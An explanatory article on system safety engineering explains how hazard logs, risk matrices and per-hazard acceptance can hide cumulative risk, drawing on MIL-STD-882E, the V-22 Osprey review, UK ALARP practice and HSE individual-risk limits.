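# When every hazard is acceptable but the total is not: controlling cumulative risk in safety programmes and AI

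## Hazards, residual risk and the decision to accept it

System safety is the part of engineering that finds the ways a machine, a plant or an activity could hurt people, and deals with them before they do. Much of the work goes into a list. Engineers write down each thing that could go wrong, judge how bad and how likely it is, add controls, and pass the remaining risk to someone with the authority to accept or refuse it. Military programmes work this way, and AI companies keep similar lists for their models, often called *risk registers*.

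Officials accept hazards one at a time, but the people on board or nearby are exposed to all of them. A programme can have sound reasons for accepting each hazard and still leave those people with a higher total risk than any official would have accepted as a single figure. Keeping the total within bounds takes separate work, and industries differ considerably in how they do it.

### From a hazard to a signature

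Terms vary between industries. American military programmes take theirs from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which is still in use. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules for one test complex, ties its risk ratings to those in the standard.

A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a *mishap*, an unplanned event that kills, injures or sickens someone, or damages equipment, property or the environment. *Severity* is the size of the mishap's possible consequences. *Likelihood* (the standard uses "probability") is the chance that the mishap happens. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood. The *hazard log* is a running record of each hazard's possible mishaps, its risk scores, the controls that engineers considered, the ones they chose, proof that the chosen controls work, the hazard's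 current status, and each acceptance. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place, and the *acceptance authority* is the person whose signature allows the work to go ahead with that risk.

One hazard, followed from start to finish, makes this less abstract. P. L. Clemens (2000), a safety engineer at the contractor Sverdrup Technology, described a hazard as a brief story with a source, a mechanism and an outcome, and gave this example: inert gas leaks into an occupied confined space, displaces the oxygen, and someone suffocates. Suppose the space is a vault under an engine test stand, where a nitrogen line feeds instruments that technicians service every week. (The vault and its scores are invented; the categories are the standard's.)

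The team first picks a severity category. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or a loss of $10 million or more. At the other end, Negligible covers an injury that costs nobody a day's work, or a loss under $100,000. Suffocation is Catastrophic. Then comes likelihood, on a scale from Frequent down to Improbable, with a further level for hazards that no longer exist. The standard prefers real data on how often the thing happens. Vaults like this one rarely come with leak statistics, so the team falls back on the verbal descriptions and settles on Occasional, "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". A matrix turns the pair into a risk level. Each likelihood has a letter: A is Frequent, B Probable, C Occasional, D Remote and E Improbable. (F, Eliminated, is for the hazards that no longer exist, and they need no risk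 level.) The table shows which letters lead to which level at each severity in the Department of Defense standard:

| Severity | High risk | Serious risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | A, B, C | D | E | none |
| 2, Critical | A, B | C | D, E | none |
| 3, Marginal | none | A, B | C, D, E | none |
| 4, Negligible | none | none | A, B | C, D, E |

The vault scores 1C, which is High. That first score stays in the log as a fixed baseline.

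Next the team looks for controls, which the standard ranks by effectiveness. The best option is to remove the hazard altogether, for example by using dry air instead of nitrogen. If that is not possible, the team can change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for example by using a gas bottle too small to fill the vault. Engineered devices come next, such as a valve that shuts when the flow jumps or a fan that runs whenever the hatch is open. These are followed by warnings, such as an oxygen alarm, and then by signs, procedures, training and protective gear. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, and training or breathing apparatus can never justify rating a hazard Eliminated.

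Suppose the instruments do need nitrogen. The team fits the valve, the fan and the alarm, and aims for 1E. The severity stays at 1, because a technician still dies if all three fail. The team therefore has to reduce the likelihood, and it needs evidence that it has done so. It releases gas on purpose, measures the oxygen at head height and times the alarm. The valve sticks in one of the trials. The team can now defend a likelihood of Remote but not Improbable, so the residual risk is 1D, or Serious.

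Someone must sign to accept that risk before any technician climbs in. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks, an official one level up accepts Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition executive accepts High ones. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The vault's risk is Serious, so it needs both the higher official's signature and the users' agreement. According to a briefing for the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, an acceptance holds only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, so the signature covers only this vault and would not cover a larger gas bottle fitted later.

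If the valve had not stuck in the test, the team could have claimed Improbable, and the programme manager could have signed alone. But each level on the scale covers a wide range. A separate NDIA briefing defines Remote as anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, so two hazards with the same score may differ in likelihood by a factor of nearly a thousand. A committee chose the numbers, and it liked one in a million partly because that seemed unapproachable. The words also change meaning with scale. Remote means unlikely but possible for a single item, while for a whole fleet the standard defines it as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur".

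The US Department of Defense has dropped the term *residual risk* from its system safety standard. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), used it for the risk left after engineers had applied or exhausted every control. Rodriguez (2012), in the current edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, gave two reasons for the change. The term implied that risk was accepted once, at the end, whereas policy since 2007 had required acceptance before each exposure. It also encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce them. These objections are fair, but the term is still useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that work on the risk is finished.

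### Separate bars, and the same bars end to end

Clemens's article makes its main point with two drawings. In the first, each hazard is a separate bar whose length represents its risk, and a line marks the most that the programme will tolerate. If a bar crosses the line, engineers add controls until it fits. When all the bars fit, the analysis ends and the manager signs. In the second drawing, the same bars are laid end to end. Their combined length is roughly the system's total risk, because the risks of separate hazards add if the hazards are independent, which Clemens took to be largely true. An analyst working from a list of hazards never sees this total, nor does the manager who has to accept the risk, and codes and standards seldom cover it.

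Clemens warned against concluding that a system's total risk is acceptable because each of its hazards is. He did not count the systems in which this inference had failed, and the bars in the drawing are schematic. But the argument hardly needs a survey, because nobody can justifiably call the total acceptable until someone has worked it out. The drawing's tolerance line applies only to single bars, so the total needs a separate line. Somebody has to decide how much risk from the whole system is too much, because hazard analysis alone cannot settle that.

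Clemens gave two reasons why the system with the longer hazard list is not necessarily the more dangerous one. First, hazards differ in size, so forty trivial ones may add up to less risk than three grave ones. Second, a thorough analyst finds more hazards, which makes the system look worse than a rival that nobody examined closely. A count of open hazards therefore partly measures the analyst's effort, which matters to anyone comparing programmes from the outside. Clemens proposed that analysts should describe how they searched and scored in enough detail for an independent reviewer to judge how thorough they were.

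Viewing the bars end to end also changes where a programme should spend its money. Cutting any bar by a given amount shortens the total equally, so it makes sense to fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar. That may mean eliminating two small hazards cheaply and leaving the largest one alone. Clemens added the condition that the programme has already met the codes that apply to each hazard.

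Two of his other warnings concern the bars themselves. Analysts conventionally score a hazard by its worst credible outcome, which Clemens thought could make a risk look too small. On the matrix, for example, a leak that might kill, but almost certainly never will, scores 1E, or Medium. If the same leak would also permanently injure technicians several times in the life of the vault, an analyst who scored only the deaths would miss that outcome, which scores 2B, or High. Clemens also warned that an analyst can deliberately hide an unacceptable hazard by dividing it into parts, as he showed with a vehicle's front wheel and the studs that hold it on.

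### Why programmes still go entry by entry

The one-by-one method persists mostly for practical reasons rather than through negligence. Someone can take responsibility for a single hazard and check its control. A technician can test an oxygen alarm in an afternoon, but nobody can test the total risk of the test complex in the same way. Safety codes also treat hazards one at a time, for much the same reason. They require guardrails and toeboards on open platforms, and hearing protection around loud machinery. These are good rules, and an inspector can quickly see whether someone has followed them.

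Analysts could multiply each risk's severity by its probability and add up the results, but Clemens noted that they rarely do because the data are often missing. They have only the labels from the matrix, which can't be added. The matrix doesn't define, for example, whether two Medium risks together are still Medium.

Assigning signatures by risk level widens the gap. The level of each entry determines who signs it, so a programme manager with fifty Medium entries can sign all fifty. Department of Defense programme reviews cover every Serious and High risk. Fifty Medium risks could together exceed a single Serious risk and still not come before the review under that rule, even if everyone involved did their job correctly.

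As Clemens told practitioners, a system is not acceptably safe merely because it is fully "codeworthy", or compliant with the applicable codes. Some large organisations have since moved towards this view. NASA guidance (2025), for example, is meant to move the agency away from an approach based largely on compliance with prescribed requirements.

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a turboprop, shows what can happen in practice when a programme has a long list of risks. Four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. In December 2025 Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy organisation responsible for the aircraft, published a review of the programme. The review listed a dozen unresolved risks coded I-D, the programme's notation for 1D, as The Air Current (2025) reported. Each could end in catastrophe and could be expected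 at least once in a million flight hours. Another sixteen were catastrophic but rarer. No other aircraft in the Navy's fleet had as many I-D risks. Added together, these twelve risks come to at least twelve events per million flight hours, though some of them overlap. For example, one is the cabin breaking open in a crash, and another may well have caused that crash.

The programme had logged the hazards but lacked an overall view of them. The review found that NAVAIR "does not regularly revisit airworthiness certifications and standards" to take account of accumulated risk, and Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR Affirms Osprey Safety* (2025) lists a lack of standards for cumulative risks among its findings. The aircraft had met a strict standard when it entered service, but new risks then accumulated one by one, and no rule limited their total.

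The Osprey is an untidy example, however, because slow repairs caused much of the harm. The programme first saw one clutch fault in 2010, rated it I-D, and had no effective control against its worst outcome until 2023, a year after a fatal crash that investigators tied to the fault. In *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 34 known system risks that the programme had not fully dealt with. The 28 specific to the Osprey had a median age of about nine years. GAO also found that the services had not settled who was responsible for getting known risks fixed, which takes away the main advantage of working entry by entry. A limit on the total risk would not have repaired the clutches, but it might have forced someone to choose sooner between repairing them and flying less. NAVAIR reaffirmed that the aircraft is airworthy under its established controls, and is now working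 on "clear risk thresholds".

### Three different questions

The matrix, the tests and the signature exist to establish whether each hazard is acceptable. In a well-run programme the answer is usually yes, because work stops until the hazard is acceptable.

To decide whether the total risk is acceptable, a programme needs a measure in which risks can be added, a limit to compare the total against, and someone with authority over the whole list of hazards. The nitrogen vault may be one of two hundred entries for the test complex, and the technician who climbs into it on Monday may work beside a fuel line on Tuesday.

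Clemens's long bar is based on the assumption that the hazards are largely independent, and the scores behind it are often based on the same assumption about the safeguards. In the vault, the fan and the oxygen alarm both need electricity. If they share a circuit, one blown fuse disables both, and the risk from any other hazard in the log whose score relies on that circuit rises at the same time.

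## Adding up a hazard log, and how splitting hazards hides the total

Laying Clemens's bars end to end takes only a little arithmetic. Give each hazard in the log a probability *p* that its accident happens over some fixed period, and a severity *s*, the loss if it does, counted in deaths or in money. The expected loss from the whole log is then

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

"Expected" means averaged over many identical systems. Suppose gas leaks kill one technician in every thousand such systems, and fires kill two people in every thousand. A thousand systems will then have three deaths on average, whether the leaks and fires strike the same systems or different ones. Clemens based his sum on the hazards being independent, but expected losses add even when they aren't.

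The total will still be too low if an accident's probability leaves out the times another accident triggers it. It will be too high if analysts count the same loss more than once where entries overlap, as some of the Osprey's do.

The chance of having *at least one* accident is a different quantity. It can never exceed p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, because that sum counts a system with two accidents twice. If the hazards are independent, the chance is exactly

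1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance of escaping one hazard, and their product is the chance of escaping all of them. With thirty independent hazards at 5% each, the plain sum is 1.5, which can't be a probability but is the average number of accidents. The exact formula gives a 79% chance of at least one accident. Safety engineers mostly work with much smaller probabilities, for which the sum and the exact formula hardly differ. Eighty independent hazards at 5 in 100,000 each sum to 4 in 1,000, and the exact answer is 3.992 in 1,000. When accidents tend to cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the expected loss is the same, so losses are larger when accidents do happen.

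### One vault, logged five ways

Suppose the programme that owns the nitrogen vault limits the risk of death from each hazard to 1 in 10,000 over the life of the facility. Its engineers estimate the chance of a technician suffocating at 3 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.) The hazard exceeds the limit, so someone has to pay for a better valve. The table shows what happens if the analyst instead splits the same hazard into several smaller ones.

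| How the analyst logs the vault | Entries | Chance per entry | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one accident: a technician suffocates | 1 | 3 in 10,000 | fails | 3 in 10,000 |
| By cause: stuck valve, cracked line, loose fitting and so on | 6 | 5 in 100,000 | all pass | 3 in 10,000 |
| By component: valve, regulator, hose, gauge, coupling | 5 | 6 in 100,000 | all pass | 3 in 10,000 |
| By operating phase: filling, servicing, purging, standby | 4 | 7.5 in 100,000 | all pass | 3 in 10,000 |
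| By cause and phase together | 24 | 1.25 in 100,000 | all pass | 3 in 10,000 |

The technician's chance of dying is the same in every row. When a limit applies only to single entries, the total can be as high as the limit multiplied by the number of entries, and the analyst chooses that number. The total can also be too high without any attempt to hide it. A large test complex can easily have eighty separate hazards that could kill someone. If each carried a risk of 5 in 100,000, half the limit, together they would come to 4 in 1,000, forty times the limit for a single hazard.

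Splitting a hazard can also change who has to accept the risk. A Catastrophic hazard with a likelihood of 2 in 1,000 is above the Remote band, which ends at 1 in 1,000, so its risk is High and the service's top acquisition executive has to accept it. If it is split into three equal causes, each is Remote, and the log has three Serious entries for the official one level below to accept. Reaching Medium, where the programme manager can sign alone, would be far harder, because each entry would have to fall below one in a million, and that would take more than two thousand entries. The matrix's wide bands therefore provide some accidental protection against splitting, except for hazards that start close to the edge of a band.

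Analysts still need to split a hazard such as "suffocation" into specific causes, such as a faulty valve, so that designers know what to fix. The mistake is to apply the risk limit to each cause separately.

Programmes can also divide a hazard in other ways. According to an NDIA briefing, the likelihood figures in the 2000 edition of the American standard applied to an individual item rather than a fleet, while the previous edition left this open. If a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each vehicle, the chance that it occurs in at least one vehicle in a fleet of five thousand is about 5%. A manager can also spread one exposure over several people, or one large change over several years.

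### The wheel that never comes off

Anyone who suspects that the vault has been split into smaller hazards can add up their risks to get the true figure, but addition doesn't help in Clemens's example of a vehicle's front wheel.

The example starts with a hazard in which a front wheel comes off at highway speed, the driver can no longer steer, and the crash kills someone. An analyst rating this hazard has to consider every credible way the wheel could come off. For a vehicle meant for rough duty, the risk might well be unacceptable, and the maker would then have to redesign the vehicle or restrict it to lighter work.

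Now suppose the analyst examines the parts instead, and records a single mounting stud whose threads fail to hold the nut. That failure kills nobody, because the designer made the other studs strong enough to take the load. The same is true of each of the other studs when it is considered alone. As the analyst adds them, the log grows longer and, as Clemens pointed out, the analysis often appears more thorough. But the log no longer includes the fatal crash, so the stud entries add up to roughly the price of some studs.

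Each cause in the vault could kill on its own, so dividing that hazard reduced the probability of each entry but not its severity. The studs, by contrast, back each other up. If each is logged separately, the severity rating drops sharply, because people die only when several studs fail together, and no entry covers that.

The remedy is to work downwards from the accident as well as upwards from the parts. Engineers have had tools for both for decades. *Failure modes and effects analysis* goes through the components and identifies what happens if each one fails. *Fault tree analysis* starts with the accident and identifies the combinations of failures that could cause it. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), which buys and supports equipment for the UK's armed forces, recommends alternating between them in its leaflet *System Safety Risk Management* (2019). The leaflet uses a generator as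 its example. A study of the generator's failure modes shows what happens to the whole platform if it stops, supplies the wrong voltage or catches fire. If one of those outcomes is critical, the team draws a fault tree to find the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Drawing a fault tree for the wheel example would put the crash back in the log.

### Why two Mediums have no sum

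This arithmetic requires probabilities, but many logs contain only matrix codes, such as the vault's 1D. These codes are labels, so adding them together is meaningless.

The codes can be converted back to probabilities, but the bands are so wide that the total is imprecise. Remote runs from one in a million to one in a thousand because, as an NDIA briefing explains, the scale had too few levels to move by factors of ten. Ten entries coded 1D could therefore total anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A single hazard at the low end of that range would still be Serious, while one at the high end would be High. Improbable has an upper limit but no lower one, so five hundred Improbable entries might total 1 in 2,000 or practically nothing.

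The severity categories are a further problem because they mix different sorts of harm. Catastrophic covers both a death and a $10 million loss without injuries. Even when every loss is in dollars, the ratings can put hazards in the wrong order. A $10 million loss with a likelihood of 2 in a million is Catastrophic and Remote, so it is rated Serious, although its expected cost is $20. A $50,000 loss that happens ten times in the life of the item is Negligible and Frequent, so it is rated only Medium, although its expected cost is $500,000. A programme that worked its way down from the Serious entries would deal with the $10 million hazard first, despite its much lower expected cost.

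Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are built into the method. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In one example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and the matrix has four cells, divided at one half on each scale. A hazard above one half on both scales is High, one below on both is Low, and the rest are Medium. Suppose also that worse accidents are rarer, as they usually are, so that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has a likelihood of 0.65, so it is rated Medium, and its risk is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.35 has a likelihood of 0.40, so it is rated Low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as much. In this example no Medium hazard is riskier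 than any Low one, so the programme would do better to pick hazards at random than to follow the matrix.

Replies to Cox have mostly tried to repair the matrix. In 2012, E. S. Levine proposed that each step on both axes should multiply the value by a constant factor, which suits risks ranging from one in ten to one in a million far better than equal steps do. Nijs Jan Duijm also looked at scaling in a 2015 review, but preferred to replace the cells with a diagram that plots each hazard as a point on continuous scales. Duijm also discussed a partial defence of the odd rankings. An organisation may want to treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same expected loss, and can colour its matrix accordingly. That could excuse some of the gap between the $20 hazard and the half-million-dollar one, but probably not a factor of 25,000.

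In its leaflet, DE&S takes a more modest view, which many practitioners would probably share. It treats the matrix as a broad indication of which risks matter most rather than an absolute measure of risk, so teams should go on to quantify any risk in its upper regions. A matrix used only for sorting withstands much of Cox's criticism. But defence programmes on both sides of the Atlantic also use it to decide who may accept a risk, so a hazard in the wrong cell goes to the wrong person for acceptance. The repairs help only a little with adding up risks. Evenly spaced bands would narrow the range of possible totals, but teams would still have to convert the codes to numbers before adding them.

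### Judging the accident instead of the cause

If the problem comes from applying a risk limit to fragments of a hazard, the programme should recombine the fragments before applying the limit.

The team first lists accidents at the level where somebody gets hurt, such as a technician suffocating in the vault, a fuel line burning or a pressure vessel bursting. It then lists each cause under the resulting accident. If any one cause is enough to produce the accident, the team adds the probabilities. If several things have to fail together, as with the studs, it uses a fault tree. It compares the accident with the limit only after combining the causes. The vault's six causes total 3 in 10,000, so the vault fails, as it should have from the start.

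The next step is to add up the accidents. Suppose the fuel fire has a likelihood of 2 in 10,000 and would kill three people, and the vessel has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 and would kill one. The expected number of deaths is 0.0003 for the vault, 0.0006 for the fire and 0.0001 for the vessel, or 0.001 altogether. The chance of at least one fatal accident is about 6 in 10,000. The fire is less likely than the suffocation but accounts for most of the expected deaths, which might well change how the programme spends its money. Injuries and property damage must be totalled separately, unless the programme is willing to assign a monetary value to a life.

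The programme then compares the total with a limit on the whole, and someone with authority over the whole decides whether to go ahead.

American officials came close to writing the first step into their standard. A 2009 NDIA briefing set out plans for a change to the edition then in force, MIL-STD-882D (2000). Its promoters wanted mandatory definitions, a new or updated entry for "causal factor", and less confusion between mishap, hazard and risk. A team needs those distinctions to tell six hazards from one hazard with six causes. The change never came out under that name. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) replaced that edition directly, but it does make the definitions mandatory. It defines a causal factor as one or several mechanisms that trigger a hazard, which may then result in a mishap. That definition gives an analyst little support for logging a stuck valve as a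 separate hazard, at least if the valve's only role is to let nitrogen into the vault. But it does little to stop someone determined to split hazards, because almost any cause can be described as a condition that could lead to harm.

### What the American standard requires

MIL-STD-882E is still the edition in force, with amendments published as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard has no step for calculating total risk.

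If a contract cites the standard without naming a task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory for the contractor. The general requirements in the 2012 text describe a process of eight elements, from documenting the approach to managing the accepted risks for the rest of the system's life. None of the eight is adding up the risks. No optional task is devoted to it either, although these tasks include analyses of whole systems and of systems of systems. Such analyses may well reveal hazards that nobody would find in a single subsystem, but those hazards are added to the log as further entries.

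The standard's definitions also treat hazards one at a time. It defines "event risk" as the risk associated with a hazard during an event, such as a day of flight tests, rather than the total risk of that event. "Acceptable risk" is whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Acceptability therefore depends on the authority's signature, and the authority signs for each risk separately.

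In the older edition, from 2000, the Department of Defense required that the residual mishap risk "associated with an individual system" be reported to the appropriate authority and accepted. This could be read as requiring a single figure per system. But the edition told programmes what to do but not how, an approach the NDIA briefing describes as overdone, and a programme could meet the wording by submitting a list instead.

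A contract can require a total, and a revision of the standard could require one for everyone. DeLuca (2024), in a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, described a working group that was reviewing the standard for gaps and planned to meet six times between August and October of that year. If the group recommended a revision and a senior body agreed, the Air Force would prepare it as MIL-STD-882F.

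### Cumulative risk in British and Swedish defence

Other countries' defence agencies are more explicit. FMV, which buys equipment for the Swedish armed forces, calls the combined figure "total system risk". The UK's guidance goes into more detail about what to do with it.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers usually call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In defence procurement, a risk is ALARP once the cost of reducing it further, including any loss of military capability, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Journey to ALARP*, a DE&S presentation for staff who manage safety risk, applies this test to a product's cumulative risk as well as its individual risks, and says teams should routinely review both. A project's safety committee sets the criteria for tolerable risk with the *duty holder*,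 the person responsible for the risk to life, and should choose them so that "the aggregated risk posed by the whole system can be assessed".

The presentation also lets us calculate the effect of splitting hazards. In its worked example, an accident that would kill two people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the equipment has twenty years left to run. At £2 million per death, preventing the accident is worth £4,000 a year. To show that a safety measure is grossly disproportionate, the team must show that it costs more than a multiple of that value, set by the risk's class: ten for Class A, six for Class B, and so on down to one for Class D. If the accident is in Class B, the team should expect to adopt any measure that costs less than £24,000 a year, or £480,000 over the twenty years.

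Suppose now that someone logs the accident as six causes, each unlikely enough to fall into Class D. Preventing each cause is worth about £667 a year, and the multiple is one, so the six together justify £80,000 of spending over the twenty years. That is a sixth of the earlier figure, for the same two deaths at the same likelihood. A ventilation system that dealt with all six causes for £10,000 a year would be required if the accident were assessed as a whole, but would be rejected if its cost were compared with the value of preventing any one cause.

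DE&S uses "risk budget" to mean these sums of money, not a ceiling on total risk. It says teams need oversight of the cumulative risk to spend the budget well, since a real hazard log contains many accidents in different classes. The presentation includes no numerical limit on cumulative risk. Projects set their own targets, and the DE&S leaflet allows these to cover either specific accidents or the total risk to individuals or groups. For low-risk systems, and for others early in their development, it also allows a target such as "no Class B or higher risks". A project could meet that target with any number of Class C risks, so the total could still be unacceptable.

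### False precision, and the price of looking harder

Engineers who dislike totals tend to object that the inputs are guesses. The sum of eighty guesses looks more precise than it is, and a manager who would have questioned a single "Remote" rating may simply accept "4 in 1,000". DE&S itself warns that unrealistic or unmeasurable targets can waste a project's money or leave it unable to show that it has met them.

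The objection has force, though less than it might seem, because a programme rarely needs the total itself. It usually needs to know only whether the total is above or below the limit. For example, the sum of twelve entries coded 1D lies between 12 in a million and 12 in 1,000, which is a very wide range. If the limit is 2 in 100, the whole range is below it and the team can stop. If the limit is 5 in a million, the whole range is above it and the total fails. When the limit falls within the range, the team has to narrow the range, starting with the entries that could contribute most, which deserved a closer look anyway. Reporting the range rather than a single figure also removes most of the total's false authority.

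Bias is harder to deal with than vagueness. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel in the sum. But safety analysts often round up on purpose, and eighty estimates that are each five times too high give a total that is five times too high. This caution does little harm in a single entry, but in the total it can make an acceptable system look unacceptable. Analysts then need a best estimate alongside the cautious one, which is extra work, and some will be reluctant to endorse the lower number.

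Clemens noted that a careful analyst's system looks worse than a careless one's, and a limit on total risk makes that difference matter more. If two contractors work to the same limit, the one that stops looking for hazards early is more likely to pass. Assessing accidents instead of their individual causes removes part of this penalty for thoroughness. An analyst who finds that the vault's stuck valve can stick in four different ways has divided up a known risk, and the total stays the same. Finding a seventh way for nitrogen to get in does raise the total, but only because the earlier total was too low. Contractors therefore still have an incentive not to find the seventh way. A programme can reduce that incentive by setting aside part of the limit for undiscovered hazards, and a larger part where the search was less thorough. The size of that reserve is a matter of judgement, and contractors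 will argue about it.

Judging a programme by its total risk also permits trades that many people would refuse. In expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one. A programme could leave a grave hazard alone and offset it by reducing fifty small ones. This is a good reason to keep the limits on single hazards and assess the total as well, much as DE&S asks its teams to review both.

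Even a correct total doesn't show who bears the risk. If eighty hazards add up to 4 in 1,000, the risk might be spread across eighty people in different buildings, each facing 5 in 100,000, or one technician whose rounds go past every hazard might face all of it.

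## Limits on one person's total risk

A technician who passes every hazard on a site needs a limit on the total risk from all of them. Some regulators set a limit on *individual risk*, the chance that one particular person dies in a given year. Splitting a hazard into six log entries doesn't affect whether a site meets this limit, because the same person still faces all six.

The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear stations is tolerable for workers and the public. HSE did so, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to hazards in general.

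The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who may have to bear a risk for the benefit of society. HSE regards a risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It regards a risk below one in a million, for either group, as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further reduction. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The table compares these figures with death rates that HSE gave at the time.

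| Limit or death rate | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|
| **Limit for workers** | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Limit for the public** | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (except at sea), 1999/2000 | 1 in 12,984 |
| Mining and quarrying, 1999/2000 | 1 in 14,564 |
| Construction, 1999/2000 | 1 in 21,438 |
| Service sector, 1999/2000 | 1 in 388,565 |
| **Broadly acceptable, for both groups** | 1 in a million |
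| Gas fires, explosions and poisoning among the public, 1994–99 | 1 in 1,510,000 |

Even in the most dangerous industries, the average risk was less than a tenth of the worker limit. HSE acknowledged that its limits, which it had derived for the activities that are hardest to control, "rarely bite". According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at work is now below 1 in 100,000 a year. But these are averages, and the construction figure combines site office staff with roofers, the kind of high-risk workers the limit is meant to protect.

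HSE describes the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense rather than rigid benchmarks. In 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

### Which hazards count

HSE's wording leaves some doubt about which risks an employer must add up. It describes the framework as measuring the risk from "a particular hazardous activity", and a company could try to call every task a separate activity. The comparisons in the table suggest a broader reading, because an industry's death rate includes all fatal accidents, including those from falls, vehicles and machinery. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, also defines the risk broadly, requiring an employer to address the reasonably foreseeable hazardous events that arise from its work activities. On this broader reading, all the accident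 hazards of one employer's work count together towards the limit.

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a 2018 paper by practitioners Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, goes further and defines individual risk as the total risk from every hazard a person faces, at work and at home. HSE's limit can't apply to that total, at least if "every hazard" includes illness, because HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, which is ten times the worker limit.

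Harmful substances are mostly left out of the total too, because regulators set exposure limits for them one substance at a time, usually without estimating a probability of death. A welder's accident risk and fume exposure may both be within their limits, but they can't be added together because they have no common unit.

### Ten hazards and four technicians

Suppose a test complex has one technician and ten hazards, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of killing the technician in a given year. Each hazard's risk is a fifth of the worker limit, but together they come to 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. Over a forty-year career, the technician would have a 7.7% chance of dying in one of these accidents, compared with 3.9% at the limit.

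The manager could make the work safer, or hire three more technicians and give each of the four a quarter of the rounds. Each person's risk would then be 5 in 10,000, half the limit, but the expected number of deaths would still be 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years on average. With 2,000 technicians, each would face a risk of one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable, and the expected number of deaths would still be the same. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* calls dividing up risk in this way salami-slicing.

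If nobody can make a dangerous job safer, it is fairer for four people to carry a quarter of the risk each than for one person to carry it all. But compliance with a limit on individual risk doesn't show whether an employer removed hazards or hired more people.

HSE addresses this by assessing the risk to a *hypothetical person* instead of whoever is on the rota. The assessor assigns this person fixed characteristics and a fixed pattern of exposure, such as being in good health and working exactly forty hours a week near the hazard. HSE gives the example of an employer who keeps dismissing and replacing workers so that nobody is exposed for long. The hypothetical worker stays for the whole year, so the turnover does not lower the assessed risk. In the test complex, the assessor would imagine one technician doing all the rounds and get a risk of 2 in 1,000, however many people the manager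 hired. HSE also expects standard precautions to be in place however brief the exposure, so a machine that needs a guard must have one even if it runs for only five minutes.

Spreading the same total risk over more people, like splitting an accident into causes, can also reduce what an employer has to spend on safety. In its note for inspectors, HSE sets the threshold for gross disproportion at ten or more times the benefit near the unacceptable limit, but perhaps only one or two times near the broadly acceptable level. HSE values preventing a death at about £1 million in the note, so removing all ten hazards is worth £2,000 a year. With two technicians, each exactly at the limit, the most the employer could be required to spend on removing them would be at least £20,000 a year. With 2,000 technicians, that maximum could fall to between £2,000 and £4,000 a year, although the expected number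 of deaths would be the same.

### From one person to one source

An engineer designing a single valve or train can't assess everything that might kill the people nearby, so the engineer needs a limit for that one source of risk. Setting the limit means deciding how much of a person's total allowable risk may come from that source.

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes one way to do this, called *minimum endogenous mortality*. It starts from the death rate of people aged roughly 5 to 15, the age group with the lowest rate, which it takes to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add no more than about 5% of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The 5% comes from assuming that a person is exposed to about twenty such systems, whose full allowances would add up to the starting rate.

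The result depends on what counts as a system. If a railway is one system, a passenger's risk from it is limited to 1 in 100,000. If the trains, the signalling and the level crossings are three systems, the same passenger could face 3 in 100,000 even though each system would pass, just as each hazard in the nitrogen vault did.

Chemical companies often use *layer-of-protection analysis*, which assesses one accident scenario at a time, such as a fuel tank overflowing. Analysts estimate how often the scenario would begin, reduce that figure for each safeguard that might stop it, and compare the result with a target. If it exceeds the target, the plant needs another safeguard or a more reliable one. Companies set their own targets, and Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, have seen similar plants use targets that differ by orders of magnitude.

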